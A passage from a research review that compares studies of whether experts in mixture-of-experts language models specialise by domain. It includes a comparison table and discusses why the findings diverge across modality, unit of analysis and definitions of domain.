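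According to Marsili and colleagues, a training method called EMO changes the pre-training of a text-only model to encourage experts to organise by domain. As with the removable modules discussed earlier, success would show that training can produce this division, but not that ordinary training does.

### Where the studies disagree

The numbers in the last column refer to the five claims set out at the start: visible separation, separation in the feature space, semantic separation, use and location.

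| Study | Models | Unit | Method | Main finding | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsili and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B, Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Activations and experts | t-SNE, kNN purity, expert overlap, fine-tuning | Image patches group by dataset and domain, text more by part of speech | 1 and 2 for images, with some support for 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Groups of experts | Routing at the last token, masking | Domains share most of their top experts | None; evidence against 5 for the most-used experts |
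| Herbst and colleagues | 12 models for probes, three for descriptions | Neurons and experts | Sparse probes, automatic descriptions, attribution | Many experts do narrow jobs | Some support for 5, but mostly for narrow jobs |
| Zhou and colleagues | OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models | Neurons | Importance scores, ablation, pruning | Domains use different neurons in mixed experts | 2, with some support for 3 and 4 |
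| Tangtartharakul and Storrs | Small image models | Experts | Routing, response size, probes | Routing suggests categories, responses often follow texture or shape | 2 for living and artificial things; evidence against inferring 3 from routing |
| Raman and colleagues | OLMoE, JetMoE-8B, DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Experts | UMAP, counts of expert use | Routing differs between biomedical and legal prompts | 1 |

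Part of the apparent conflict comes from differences in modality. Marsili and colleagues found the clearest domain structure in image patches, while Wang and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues studied text. For text, Marsili and colleagues also found that part of speech matters at least as much as domain, which fits the grammatical experts that Herbst and colleagues describe.

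More of the difference comes from the unit of analysis, which can be the expert or the neuron. Two domains can use the same eight experts but weight them differently and rely on different neurons inside them. A high Jaccard index for experts is therefore compatible with the low neuron overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured.

"Domain" also means different things in these studies. Wang and colleagues compared nine domains, all consisting of English multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues compared texts that also differed in format, and sometimes in language, so one would expect a sharper separation even from the same model. Herbst and colleagues grouped words instead of documents.

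These differences don't settle how much the routing of text depends on subject. Wang and colleagues emphasise how much domains share, while Zhou and colleagues find clear preferences, although both groups studied versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. To resolve this, researchers would need to use the same questions in several formats, record the routing of every token, and compare the routing weights as well as the lists of experts. If the overlap between law and medicine stayed near 0.87 across all tokens, few experts could belong to one domain alone. If it fell to around 0.14, the Standing Committee would mostly reflect the end of a multiple-choice prompt.

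Researchers also disagree about which description fits an expert best. Marsili and colleagues might label an expert "mathematics" where Herbst and colleagues would write "digits after an equals sign", and both labels could fit the same passages. A fair test would use each label to predict when the expert is active in new text. The narrow label would need to predict this better in recipes and sports results, which contain digits but little mathematics, and the broad label would need to do so in proofs written entirely in words.

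The mixture-of-experts language models behind the main comparisons have open weights and are small by current standards. Most have no more than about 35 billion parameters, though Mixtral-8x7B, part of Herbst and colleagues' probing comparison, has about 47 billion. They use two to eight routed experts per token, from pools of 8 to 256 per layer. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model and Kimi K3 are much bigger and have more routed experts per layer. With so many experts, each could be more specialised, or many could be near-duplicates. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to hold in larger models with similarly sparse routing, but they could not test the largest ones, so the results may not carry over.
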